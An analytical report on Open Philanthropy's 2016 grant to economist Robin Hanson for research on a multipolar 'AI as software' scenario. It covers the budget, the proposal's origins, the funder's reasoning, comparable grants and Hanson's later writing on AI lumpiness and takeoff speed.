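# Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant for Robin Hanson's research on AI scenarios

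## The grant and the research it was meant to pay for

In June 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, recommended a grant of $264,525 to George Mason University in Virginia for three years of research by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson was to study what would happen to society if artificial intelligence reached human ability the way most software has improved so far, by accumulating many separate programs, with no single company or government controlling the result. According to Open Philanthropy's public grant page, *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*, part of the money would pay for a research assistant, and the work would ideally result in a book.

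Before turning to economics, Hanson took degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to *Robin D. Hanson*, his George Mason University faculty page. He worked on machine learning at Lockheed in the 1980s. He then took a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology and joined George Mason in 1999. Economists know him mostly for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He also writes about the far future. In *AI As Software Grant*, the blog post announcing the award, he wrote that he had held grants before but never one for his futurist work.

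Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2016 it was called the Open Philanthropy Project, and it did not become a separate organisation until June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had directed more than $4 billion of the couple's giving to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Hanson's grant was part of its programme on risks from advanced AI.

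### What the money covered

Two figures for the grant are in circulation, and both are right. Hanson's announcement has the original $264,525. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy added $12,910 and changed the total on its page to $277,435, which is also the amount in Good Ventures' *George Mason University — Research into Future AI Scenarios*. The addition bought no extra research. George Mason had raised its price for "teaching buyouts", payments from a grant that release a professor from courses he would otherwise have to teach. (The university's policy school, for example, lets its faculty buy out up to three courses a year, under the Schar School's *Schar Course Buyout Policy* (2026).)

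The original budget is public in *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, the proposal that George Mason University prepared for Open Philanthropy. The budget covers 25 May 2016 to 24 May 2019, at a little under $90,000 a year.

| Item | Three-year total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's salary, academic year | $64,332 | 24% |
| Hanson's salary, summer | $41,639 | 16% |
| Research assistant's wages | $92,968 | 35% |
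| Fringe benefits | $31,120 | 12% |
| Travel | $7,418 | 3% |
| Computer and software | $3,000 | 1% |
| Overhead | $24,048 | 9% |
| **Total** | **$264,525** | **100%** |

Almost all of the grant paid for people's time. Hanson's two salary lines come to about $106,000, or 40% of the total. Most of the fringe benefits (the employer's costs on top of pay) were also for him, because the university charged 33.1% on academic-year salaries and only 7.3% on summer pay and the assistant's wages. With benefits included, Hanson cost about $130,000 and the assistant about $100,000. The travel money was for one conference in the United States and one abroad each year. Open Philanthropy capped overhead, the university's charge for buildings and administration, at 10% of the direct costs, or 9% of the total.

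Under the budget, Hanson committed a quarter of each nine-month academic year and half of each summer to the research, or 3.75 months a year. Over three years, that adds up to a little more than eleven months of his working time. The plan also included an assistant, whom he had yet to find.

### A proposal written for another funder

Hanson wrote the research plan in the same file a year before the grant, for a different funder. He dated it 17 May 2015 and addressed it to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Elon Musk had promised the institute $10 million that January for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute ran a competition to award the first part. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications requesting some $100 million in total. The institute invited roughly the strongest quarter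 to send full proposals by 17 May, the date on Hanson's plan, so he had very probably passed the first round.

Hanson did not win. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, published that summer, names the leaders of 37 funded projects, and he is not among them. Whether the review panel turned him down or he withdrew is not publicly known. Open Philanthropy helped fund the competition, and its staff read first-round applications and attended the panel's final meeting, but it has said that it cannot share rejected proposals. It did disclose that the institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. The amount Hanson requested in 2015 is unknown, but the 2016 version of the project cost more than $250,000, so the size of his request may have played a part. Open Philanthropy's staff may also have first learned of the plan through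 this competition, though that is a guess.

Hanson did not revise the text for Open Philanthropy. The version in Open Philanthropy's file still ends by warning that if the Future of Life Institute did not pay for the analysis, probably nobody would do it for a while.

### The book that came first

Hanson's main argument that he could do the work was that he had just done something similar. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), which Oxford University Press published in the same month as the grant, describes a world run by brain emulations, which he calls "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular human brain that passes signals in the same pattern and therefore thinks and behaves as that person would. Anyone with the hardware could copy an em that had learned a job and put a million copies to work.

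For the new project, Hanson proposed to reuse the method behind his em scenario with a different starting assumption. In the earlier work, he assumed one technology, cheap emulations, and repeatedly applied standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out what they implied for wages, cities, law or war. This produced a single consistent scenario in unusual detail.

Hanson was asking for money to study a future that he had argued was less likely to come next than the one in *The Age of Em*. The book depends on emulations arriving while every other kind of AI is less than halfway to human ability. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on the book's premise, Hanson defended that ordering by arguing that AI built by the usual methods would need centuries at past rates of progress. The new project would instead assume that the usual methods reached human ability first.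 A conditional forecast needs only an assumption worth exploring, however, and Hanson claimed only that his would cover "a non-trivial fraction of interesting cases".

### Four ways to divide the question

Hanson opened the proposal by arguing that safety measures that work in every possible future tend to be expensive, so anyone who wants to reduce the risks of AI benefits from knowing which future to prepare for. He then classified studies of AI futures along four dimensions and said where his project fell on each.

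Hanson planned to study the consequences of advanced AI rather than the path that leads to it. He meant to cover the consequences both during and after the transition to a world dominated by AI, and to give the transition itself more attention than he had in the book.

He can also suppose that control is concentrated or dispersed. In a *unipolar* outcome, one actor or tight coalition decides what happens, while in a *multipolar* outcome, many independent actors have influence. Hanson chose the multipolar case, as he had with ems. He cited being an economist as a qualification, because economists mostly study situations in which many parties pursue their own ends and nobody is in charge.

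Hanson listed three candidates for the first kind of AI to match human beings: brain emulations, a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, and a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds. He chose the second for his research.

The last division is the one economists draw between *positive* analysis, which predicts what will happen, and *normative* analysis, which recommends what somebody should do about it. Hanson promised a mostly positive study. Open Philanthropy paid for it from a budget for reducing risk, though the study was not meant to produce a list of recommendations.

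Together, these choices make up what can be called the AI-as-software scenario. Human-level AI results mainly from the continued accumulation of software tools and packages, nobody dominates making or using them, and the tools have "distributions of cost and value correlations similar to those seen so far". The last condition matters most, because past data can bear on the future only if it holds. It implies that if most programs have been costly to adapt to new settings, AI programs will be too, and that if a typical advance in software has helped with a narrow range of tasks, so will a typical advance in AI.

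Hanson defended the condition in an interview five weeks before the budget period began. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), staff recorded his view that the past half-century of software should be the reference point unless someone has a specific reason to expect AI to differ. He expected no great difference because he thought the brain consists of many modules with different structures, and the more modules a system has, the less an improvement to any one of them helps the whole. He thought such complex systems usually get better through many small changes.

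This also links the multipolar assumption to the assumption about software. If advances are small and narrow, a firm that makes one gains an edge in its own line of business but not over the whole economy, and other firms copy the advance or trade with its owner. Someone who expects a few deep insights to produce general intelligence will reject both assumptions. Open Philanthropy saw some possibility of such insights, and its main worry about the grant was that AI might turn out to be unlike other software.

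### The plan, year by year

Hanson summed up his method as "collect, apply, and refine", with roughly a year for each.

In the first year, Hanson would collect the best existing models that relate a program's cost and value to factors such as the range of tasks it handles, the number of earlier attempts at the same problem and how much the setting it runs in varies. The costs include writing and testing the code, extending it later and adapting it to new settings. Other models describe how much the productivity of programmers and their tools varies from task to task. Where he found no model specific to software, he would borrow one from a related industry.

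In the second year, Hanson would apply the models to AI systems close to human level, describing them in terms of the same parameters to work out what they should cost and be worth. He singled out software engineering, which matters because AI that writes AI software lowers the cost of its successors, and the speed of the whole transition depends on how strong this effect is. He expected to combine these results with ordinary knowledge of how technical and social systems behave to derive forecasts comparable in number and detail to those in *The Age of Em*.

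Hanson planned a broad, mostly verbal survey rather than a large mathematical model. He had built formal models for years, but his experience with ems had persuaded him that he would learn more from a survey for the same effort, since formal models are slow to build and narrow in scope. Formal work could come later, after somebody had checked that no basic consideration was missing. With a verbal survey, however, it is harder for readers to check where a conclusion came from and how much it would change if an assumption changed. The proposal does not discuss this drawback.

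In his June 2016 post, Hanson described the aim in more economic terms. He wanted to turn what software engineers know from practice into rough "production functions", the formulas economists use for how much output a given mix of inputs yields, with different ones for different kinds of software. He would then put these into standard growth models to model how a software sector could slowly take over the economy. His baseline assumed that software would not fundamentally change, but he thought a richer description would also help people who disagreed to state how future software would differ. He invited readers to send him such hypotheses in language that a software engineer or an economist would recognise. One reader replied that this raised a difficulty for the models. Software today counts as capital that workers use, but an AI that can do any job is in effect a worker, so at some point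 the models would have to start counting software as labour.

Hanson expected the transition to be easier to forecast in this scenario than with ems. An emulation that reproduces most of a brain, but not enough to behave like a person, cannot do a job. The economy would therefore change little until emulation worked, and then change a great deal at once. His book mostly skipped that sudden change and described the world after it. Software, however, is useful enough to sell even when it falls short of human ability. Each improvement takes over a few more tasks, so the change spreads out over time and observers can study its early stages in existing data. The argument is good within the scenario, but it assumes that AI arrives in many small pieces, so it gives no independent reason to expect a smooth transition.

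In the third year, Hanson planned to refine his results and present them in publications and talks, with detailed conclusions for technical audiences and simpler summaries for everyone else. He also planned to compare the software scenario with the em scenario. In 2015 he was noncommittal about a book: "He may even write a book similar to his book on emulations." By the time of the grant, Open Philanthropy hoped the research would culminate in one, and its planned follow-up questions included how much progress Hanson had made on "the book".

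## Why Open Philanthropy funded it, and how it compared with its other early AI grants

Open Philanthropy funded a detailed study of a future that it did not necessarily think was the most likely. On the grant page, it said it expected Hanson to collect and analyse data that might inform its thinking about AI in general, and to give others a model for analysing other scenarios. It also wanted more thoughtful analysis of AI scenarios from anyone who could provide it.

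Someone who rejects Hanson's scenario can still use good figures on what software costs to write and adapt, if he publishes them. Other researchers can copy his method only if he shows how he got from the software models to his conclusions.

### Why Hanson

Open Philanthropy gave four reasons why it thought Hanson suited the project. Staff found *The Age of Em* thoughtful, though they did not agree with all its claims and predictions, and thought the new analysis could be as good. He had outlined the project before they showed any interest, so the grant was unusually "shovel-ready". He struck them as knowledgeable about economics, AI and futurism, and as a particularly original thinker. He also wanted to study cases in which AI transforms the world. This mattered because Open Philanthropy had built its AI programme around "transformative AI". Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, defined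 this in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as, roughly, AI that brings about a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Hanson happened to have a plan for analysing the software scenario, but these reasons would equally have supported paying him to analyse almost any other future with transformative AI.

The reasons are also the staff's own impressions, and the page on Hanson's grant mentions no outside reviewer. By contrast, an expert panel chose the winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 contest, and Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had had to choose them. He was writing about technical research, so the same rule did not strictly apply to an economist's survey of a possible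 future. Still, economists who study software or technical change could have judged whether the cost models Hanson wanted to collect existed and whether they were good enough for the use he planned.

### Whether he would have done the work anyway

Open Philanthropy wrote that it did not believe Hanson would do this work in the near future without the grant. He had planned to turn to other research otherwise, and staff were "fairly confident" that no other funder was planning to support the project.

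The claim about other funders is well supported. The Future of Life Institute had not funded the project the year before, and Hanson had received no support for the years he spent on *The Age of Em*. In the proposal from George Mason University, he argued that since the em research had attracted no patrons, nobody was likely to pay for related work soon.

Hanson's own plans without the grant are less certain. He wrote in the same proposal that he "could proceed with this research agenda even without funding", although he would more likely work on something else. His em research, which included a whole book, had needed little beyond time, and as a tenured professor he could spend most of his time as he chose. The evidence that he would have dropped the software project is his own statement, made while asking for money. It may well have been accurate, and funders can rarely get better evidence.

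Some parts of the budget probably made more difference than others. The grant paid for a research assistant Hanson would not otherwise have had, and the academic-year money was meant to free him from some of his teaching. The summer salary, about $42,000 over three years, covered months when he could already choose what to work on, so its main effect was to give him a reason to choose this subject over another. Its value depends partly on what research he gave up. Open Philanthropy did not say what the alternatives were or compare them with the AI project.

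Prediction markets are an obvious candidate, and the funder's staff knew about Hanson's plans for them. GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014) records an interview by Alexander Berger, who later took part in Open Philanthropy's April 2016 conversation with Hanson. They discussed conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen if a decision goes one way or the other. Hanson said that with enough money he would set up markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive left in the next quarter. He guessed that starting them would cost about $1 million. The notes do not mention AI. In *GiveWell Interview*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that Berger had given only 60 of 1,800 words to what he considered the most important topic, why organisations are so reluctant to use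 prediction markets.

Open Philanthropy had accepted weaker evidence before that its funding was needed. In 2015 it gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's contest, even though it thought some of the winning projects were fairly likely to find money elsewhere. It did so because many others probably would not, and because it wanted the field's first formal competition to go well for the academics who entered.

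### The main reservation

Open Philanthropy's main concern was that it "might later conclude that the scenario analyzed was foreseeably very unlikely", for instance because advanced AI turned out to be very different from other software. The word "foreseeably" limits this concern to scenarios that a careful person could already have ruled out in 2016, since anyone who funds detailed scenarios has to expect that most will never come true.

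In the April conversation, Karnofsky and Berger asked Hanson about a "hard takeoff", in which a single AI becomes vastly more capable within weeks or days and gains a decisive advantage. Open Philanthropy recorded its own view alongside his. Partly because of what AI researchers had told its staff, it saw some possibility that a few more advances about as significant as recent ones in deep learning would solve most or all of the remaining problems on the way to transformative AI. If that is right, fifty years of ordinary software development are a poor guide to future progress in AI.

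Hanson's main objection, that the brain has many modules, is a good argument against the idea that a few insights would directly raise performance on many tasks. Open Philanthropy found a different version more plausible, in which a few insights let an AI learn very quickly how to improve in many areas. The brain's many modules are weak evidence against this version, because a small set of learning algorithms might build the modules itself and produce a system as complicated as a brain.

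Hanson also had arguments from economics, which do not depend on how brains work. Growth models sometimes contain quantities that could in theory feed on each other and produce explosive growth, but he said this rarely happens in practice. He thought people immersed in computer science find a hard takeoff more plausible than people immersed in the social sciences do. He also cited the Industrial Revolution, when Europeans were better than others at producing innovations but had to trade with the rest of the world, so the innovations spread and Europe did not gain a decisive advantage. The example is awkward because European states went on to conquer much of the world. More generally, Hanson argued that an AI could leave everyone else behind only if it did not need to trade or cooperate with anyone, which he considered unlikely.

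So Open Philanthropy backed a researcher who disagreed with it about how suddenly AI might advance. His disagreement could have been a good reason for the grant. In his post on AI risk, Karnofsky worried that Open Philanthropy's closest advisers and the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, might be reinforcing its views. Hanson's scepticism would have been some protection against that, but the grant page does not mention it.

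Open Philanthropy responded to its own concern by saying that it saw value in having many potential scenarios analysed and considered the risk worth taking. This is a good argument for funding a collection of scenario studies, but a weaker one for starting with this one. A funder that can afford only a few would want some idea of how likely each scenario is, and Open Philanthropy published no estimate. Hanson answered that even people who expected AI to be different could use his description of software.

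### How the funder planned to judge the results

Open Philanthropy listed three questions for follow-up. Had Hanson found a research assistant, and how had working with that person gone? What progress had he made on the book? Did the progress "appear useful and/or insightful to us"?

These questions are easy to ask in a yearly phone call, but they do not match the reasons for the grant very well. Staff had expected data and a model for others to copy, and none of the questions is specifically about whether Hanson had assembled the data or whether anyone had adopted the method. The last question is broad enough to include both, but staff would have to answer it from their impression.

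Open Philanthropy updated the page in July 2017 without answering the questions, and the page still has no answers. It followed up more publicly on its grant to the Future of Life Institute. Recipients of that grant had to report every year, and Open Philanthropy said it intended to write publicly about their progress. It published *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) less than two years after the award. The difference in effort is understandable, since that grant was more than four times as large and supported many research teams.

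### What Open Philanthropy was trying to do in 2016

Open Philanthropy did not expect most of its grants to succeed. In an essay it published in April 2016, Karnofsky called its approach "hits-based giving". It was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value, meaning the probability-weighted average result, was high enough. In his example, spending $1 million to prevent 500 early deaths with certainty is worth the same as spending it on a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He thought that much of the best philanthropy had been risky. The Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries, for instance, led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion people from starvation.

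It is hard to see what a hit would have looked like for Hanson's grant. Karnofsky recommended asking how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its goals, but the benefits given in the published case for this grant are useful data, an example for others and ideally a book. The internal case may have been fuller. Staff usually argued for grants in internal documents, which colleagues later turned into public pages, and Karnofsky warned that the organisation did not expect to be able to justify itself fully in writing.

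A funder that expects many failures can dismiss any single failure as expected, so only counting successes and failures across many grants could test the policy. Six months after Hanson's award, Wildeford (2016) suggested such a study in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to get it done.

Open Philanthropy also had a practical reason to favour the grant. In his post on AI risk, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more and announced that the cause would be a major priority for the year. But he saw few grants that staff could investigate and recommend quickly, and he considered senior staff time scarcer than money. Hanson's proposal suited these constraints because he already had a finished plan, a budget and a recent book on a related subject.

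Hanson's project only partly fit the rest of the strategy. Karnofsky wanted people to consider different scenarios for transformative AI, but he had in mind institutions with strong policy expertise, which would work out how governments and companies should react in each scenario and look for signs that one was becoming more likely. Hanson was one economist who planned to predict consequences without recommending much.

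Karnofsky was also more concerned about misuse of AI and catastrophic accidents than about economic disruption such as job losses, which he expected to develop gradually, leave time for a response and do less extreme damage. Hanson's scenario assumes gradual change and has nobody in overall control, so much of what it could show concerns the kind of risk that Open Philanthropy had decided to worry about less. But Karnofsky preferred work that would be useful in a variety of scenarios to attempts at precise prediction, and reusable data on software would fit that preference better than Hanson's forecasts.

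### The other early grants

Hanson's grant was small by the programme's standards. In 2016 Open Philanthropy also committed $5.5 million to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, where the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues study how to make AI systems behave in line with human values. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes this as Open Philanthropy's largest grant in the field up to then. It was about twenty times the size of Hanson's.

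Hanson's grant was large for an individual researcher, though. The Future of Life Institute's first round of grants gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, an average of about $176,000 each, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Hanson received about 50% more than that average. The institute itself received $100,000 for general support in March 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support*, and another $100,000 in 2017, which Open Philanthropy expected it to spend mainly on running another call for technical research.

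The project most similar to Hanson's was AI Impacts, a small research group that investigates when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the group had won $49,310 in the 2015 contest, enough to keep a part-time researcher for another year. One of its projects looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies to judge whether AI might jump too. Hanson's scenario assumes that it will not, so the contest Open Philanthropy had helped fund was already paying for a check on one of his main assumptions when he received his grant. Open Philanthropy also gave AI Impacts a grant directly later in 2016.

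In late 2020, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He defined AI governance as the norms, policies, laws and institutions that affect how AI turns out for society. He listed every grant the organisation had made at least partly for that purpose and guessed how much of each one had served it. The table shows five of the eleven grants he listed for 2015 to 2017, along with any later grants he listed to the same recipients.

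| Year | Recipient | Purpose | Share for AI governance | Later grants, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Research contest on safe and beneficial AI | Under 35% | 2016, 2017, 2018 |
| 2016 | Robin Hanson, George Mason University | Consequences of AI as software | Over 90% | None |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | Timing and effects of human-level AI | 35–90% | 2018 |
| 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Several global catastrophic risks | Under 35% | 2018, 2020 |
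| 2017 | Allan Dafoe, Yale | Governance of AI | Over 90% | 2018, at Oxford |

Hanson's grant was Open Philanthropy's first almost entirely for the social side of AI, and the only one from 2015 or 2016 that Muehlhauser put above 90%. Open Philanthropy made three more such grants in 2017, including one to the political scientist Dafoe.

Dafoe received a second grant in 2018 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where Hanson was also a research associate. In 2020 Open Philanthropy funded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the group Dafoe had built there. Hanson received no second grant on Muehlhauser's list. This is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was disappointed, since his grant was to last until May 2019 and several other early recipients, including OpenAI, also appear only once. Still, Open Philanthropy's later spending on governance went mostly to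 organisations that could train people and advise governments.

### What it looked for later

By 2020 Muehlhauser could describe the organisation's priorities more exactly. It funded research on how AI might develop, which capabilities could have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and which "intermediate goals", such as tighter regulation, would make a good outcome more likely. It also paid for advocacy of goals it had come to believe in, building up the field, and advice to governments and companies. Hanson's project belongs with the research on how AI might develop, and was not designed to help anyone choose between intermediate goals.

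Muehlhauser's difficulty was that nobody could be sure whether reaching a given goal would do good or harm. He used two imaginary grants of $1 million to show how the risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. The other has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which halves its expected value to 20. A hits-based funder can therefore accept many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that may do harm. Hanson's project carried a fairly low risk of harm, because if an academic survey of a possible future fails, the most likely result is that few people read it.

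Open Philanthropy continued to pay for work on scenarios and forecasts, usually in other forms. In August 2023 it awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, the money went to five individual authors and a team of three. The prizes cost a little less than Hanson's original grant, and Open Philanthropy could judge the six finished essays before paying. By 2025 it also listed forecasting as a focus area separate from AI.

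Open Philanthropy's more recent *Request for proposals* on AI governance comes closer to what Hanson proposed. One of its six subject areas, "strategic analysis and threat modeling", includes research on how fast AI will take off and "reference class forecasting", which means predicting a case from the record of similar ones, as Hanson wanted to do with software. But the terms would not have suited him. Open Philanthropy asks for a clearly limited question and results that could affect strategy or policy, and it usually starts new recipients at $200,000 to $2 million a year. It now prefers to leave projects the size of Hanson's, roughly $90,000 a year, to other funders.

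## What Hanson wrote about AI as software

Hanson planned to sketch production functions, the formulas that relate software output to its inputs. Before that, as time allowed, he planned to distinguish the inputs to software, the styles of producing it, the parts of finished programs and the ways people use them.

In this invented example, a software industry's yearly output equals the square root of its number of programmers times the square root of its stock of tools and reusable code. With 100 programmers and 100 units of tools, it produces 10 × 10 = 100 units of software. The industry turns a tenth of each year's output into new tools, and nothing wears out. The table compares an industry that always has 100 human programmers with one in which software has taken over the programmers' work, so that the stock of software counts as both inputs.

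| Stock of tools | Output, 100 programmers | Yearly growth of tools | Output, software as programmer | Yearly growth of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 400 | 200 | 5% | 400 | 10% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 2.5% | 1,600 | 10% |

With human programmers, growth slows because the same people have to use ever more tools. Once software does their work, growth stops slowing. The effect of adding tools also depends on the formula. For a kind of software in which tools count for less, with the stock of tools raised to the power 0.1 and the number of programmers to the power 0.9, four times the tools would raise output by only 15%.

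### The answers to his challenge

Hanson invited readers to say how future software would differ, and promised to try to stretch his descriptions to cover the most common hypotheses. The best answer from Overcoming Bias readers concerned neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples. One reader wrote that developers train these networks on huge data sets without specifying the behaviour explicitly, and that the results are hard to test. He expected people to judge more and more software as a black box, by what it does, because they could no longer reason about how it worked inside. Another reader, who had just watched a talk by Google's Jeff Dean, reported that the company was massively scaling up both its models and their training data, and that a rapidly growing number of projects used the models.

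A third reader put a similar idea into economic terms. Suppose accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of training examples, while the cost of collecting and labelling them rises in proportion to their number. If going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 raises accuracy by some amount, raising it by the same amount again takes 100,000. If every task also needs its own data, AI will be profitable only for tasks that are valuable enough. This was close to the kind of production function Hanson wanted.

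### Posts during the grant period

Hanson returned to these questions in four posts between December 2016 and February 2019. None of them mentions the grant, so only their dates and subject connect them to it.

Hanson's *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (December 2016) compared deep learning (the training of large neural networks) to an innovation that improves only the largest pipes. Such an innovation makes for impressive demonstrations, but the total gain is modest if most of the value is in small pipes. He thought prediction from data worked the same way, and that most firms would gain more from cleaning up their data and applying simple statistics than from deep learning, which needs a lot of data and skilled staff. He concluded that the technique could not remake the world economy in two decades and that the boom "must soon bust".

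Hanson's evidence was mostly what he had heard from people in the business, but he named signs that would count against his view. If the boom were the start of an economic transformation, new revenue should be appearing across a very wide range of applications, and share prices should have risen far more. Self-driving cars alone would not be enough, because displacing most drivers over a few decades would be within the historical range. Ten more occupations of that size would have to be displaced in the same period.

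In a LessWrong discussion of *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, one reader agreed from experience. He said he had spent a summer on neural networks, mostly looking for good training data, and that with good data his older method would have worked as well and faster. Another asked whether the AI wave would bust or whether more general systems that need less supervision and data would replace it.

Hanson had held this view of AI booms before the grant. In *This Time Isn't Different*, apparently from 2014, he explained how machines could improve exponentially while jobs disappeared slowly. He supposed that the ability a machine needs to replace a worker varies across jobs by ten orders of magnitude, with the jobs spread evenly across those orders. Each tenfold improvement would then displace only another tenth of the jobs. The argument depends on the even spread, for which he gave no data.

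In August 2017, Hanson discussed how human-like software might compete with familiar computer software in *Can Human-Like Software Win?*. He argued that machines have progressed partly because computer hardware improves rapidly, while the "software" in a human brain cannot yet run on anything else. Ems (brain emulations) would remove that advantage by running human-like software on computers. Human-like software would then benefit from its fit with language, firms and law, and familiar software from its fit with computers.

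Hanson asked his Twitter followers whether human-like software or the familiar kinds would win. Only about a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the familiar kinds. Most of those who expected it to lose thought that entirely new categories of software would appear. This surprised him because the usual arguments against human-like software, such as human biases and unreliable memory, are no reason to expect a new category to beat the familiar ones. He concluded that people simply believed a lot would change. But the AI-as-software scenario leaves out new categories, and his readers had suggested a specific candidate the year before. Hanson wrote of software "that we write (or train)" as a single group, so he did not treat neural networks as new.

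### Would one AI get far ahead?

In the next two posts, Hanson defended the assumption that nobody dominates. He wrote in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (March 2018) that he expected change to be rapid once AI could replace most workers, but spread over the whole world. One team could get far ahead only if progress were unusually "lumpy", coming in a few large advances rather than many small ones. Research on innovation generally finds that most of the value comes from small advances.

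Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher who had once shared the blog with Hanson, offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. This program learned the board game Go without human knowledge of the game and then surpassed the systems that had used it. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one big earthquake, should not much change estimates of how their sizes are distributed, though two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

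He also proposed using citations to test whether machine learning is lumpier than other fields. If it is, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. A review in *Science* had reported that the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit the pattern.

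The test's weakness is that citations may reflect only a paper's rank within its field. The best idea in one field might be worth ten times the typical idea, and in another a thousand times, yet both could collect the same share of citations. Hanson added this objection to the post a few days later but thought it unlikely to be right. He then suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant. A reader also pointed out that small advances in research can lead to a sudden jump in what a technology can do. Many small improvements in nuclear physics had each added nothing to the yield of a bomb until together they produced one of about 20 kilotons.

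In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) turned from the size of advances to the size of AI systems. Eric Drexler, an early nanotechnology researcher, had proposed in a report that advanced AI could consist of many specific services, often from separate firms, with none broad enough to take over the world. Hanson compared the fear of one giant AI with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few huge monopolies. Firms grow when tasks need tight coordination or are hard to write contracts for, but otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge.

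Critics of Drexler's report answered that machine learning has different economics. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that training one system "end-to-end", from raw input to final output, had beaten systems built from separately designed parts in vision and language. If that continued, a single general system would eventually outperform a collection of services at most tasks. Hanson thought this argument was greatly exaggerated. He wrote that even the best learning systems had a lot of internal structure, and that systems of much wider scope would need much more. He compared the critics to novice programmers who underestimate how hard it is to build a large program without structure.

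This exchange comes closest to the grant's central question. Hanson relied on the history of software and firms, while his critics relied on a few years of deep learning. Neither side had measured how the cost of a general system compares with that of many narrow ones, which is the kind of figure Hanson's project was supposed to supply.

### The 2019 interview

On 5 September 2019, a little over three months after the budget period ended, Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that he thought it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He argued that people would know more and have more resources later, and that most useful safety work starts from a concrete design. He compared building up a research field at that point to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He still wanted somebody to keep checking whether it was time to do more, and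 thought a dozen people, or perhaps a hundred, could be enough.

He also said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Bergal (2019), one of the two interviewers, thought this explained much of his disagreement with people working on AI risk.

Lumpiness also affected his estimate of near-term risk. Suppose AI depends on one discovery that could come at any time, with an average wait of 200 years. The chance of it coming next year is then one in 200, high enough to justify preparing now. If AI depends instead on thousands of small steps, the total time might vary by only about 10%, and a field that is halfway there will almost certainly not finish within five years. This reasoning is sound, but it requires some idea of how far the field has come. For that, Hanson relied on experienced AI researchers, who he said uniformly thought they were not close.

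He expected many steps because he saw intelligence as a large collection of tools, most of them fairly specific. An ordinary program may have 100,000 lines of code and spend 90% of its running time in 100 of them. Someone who understood only those 100 would know what the program was doing most of the time but very little about how to rebuild it. He thought brains might be similar, with a simple structure filling most of the volume and many small, rarely used parts that had taken a long time to evolve.

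Hanson said he would change his mind if researchers built systems with different architectures, varied the effort spent on each, and found that the architecture made a large difference. A 10% difference would leave his view intact, while a factor of 100 would mean that one team could suddenly get far ahead. He also acknowledged that someone who believed existing machine learning could do basically everything with enough size, data and computing power would see things differently. He did not believe this, because machines with more computing power than a cockroach still could not do everything a cockroach does.

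### Brain code and artificial code

The post that makes the most use of software engineering is *How Does Brain Code Differ?*. The blog's *Sitemap* for 2018 does not list it, but does list a post whose title matches one of its ideas, about how the two halves of the brain divide their work. Hanson therefore probably wrote *How Does Brain Code Differ?* in 2019 or later, possibly after the grant period. It does not mention the grant.

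Hanson starts from the idea that software "rots". As programmers adapt a program to new conditions, it becomes fragile and harder to change, until they rewrite it from scratch. They slow this down by keeping the parts of a program independent (modularity), so that a change in one forces few changes elsewhere, and by replacing many similar pieces of code with one general piece (abstraction). But because memory is cheap, they can always open a blank screen and add new code, and they put only limited effort into organising it well.

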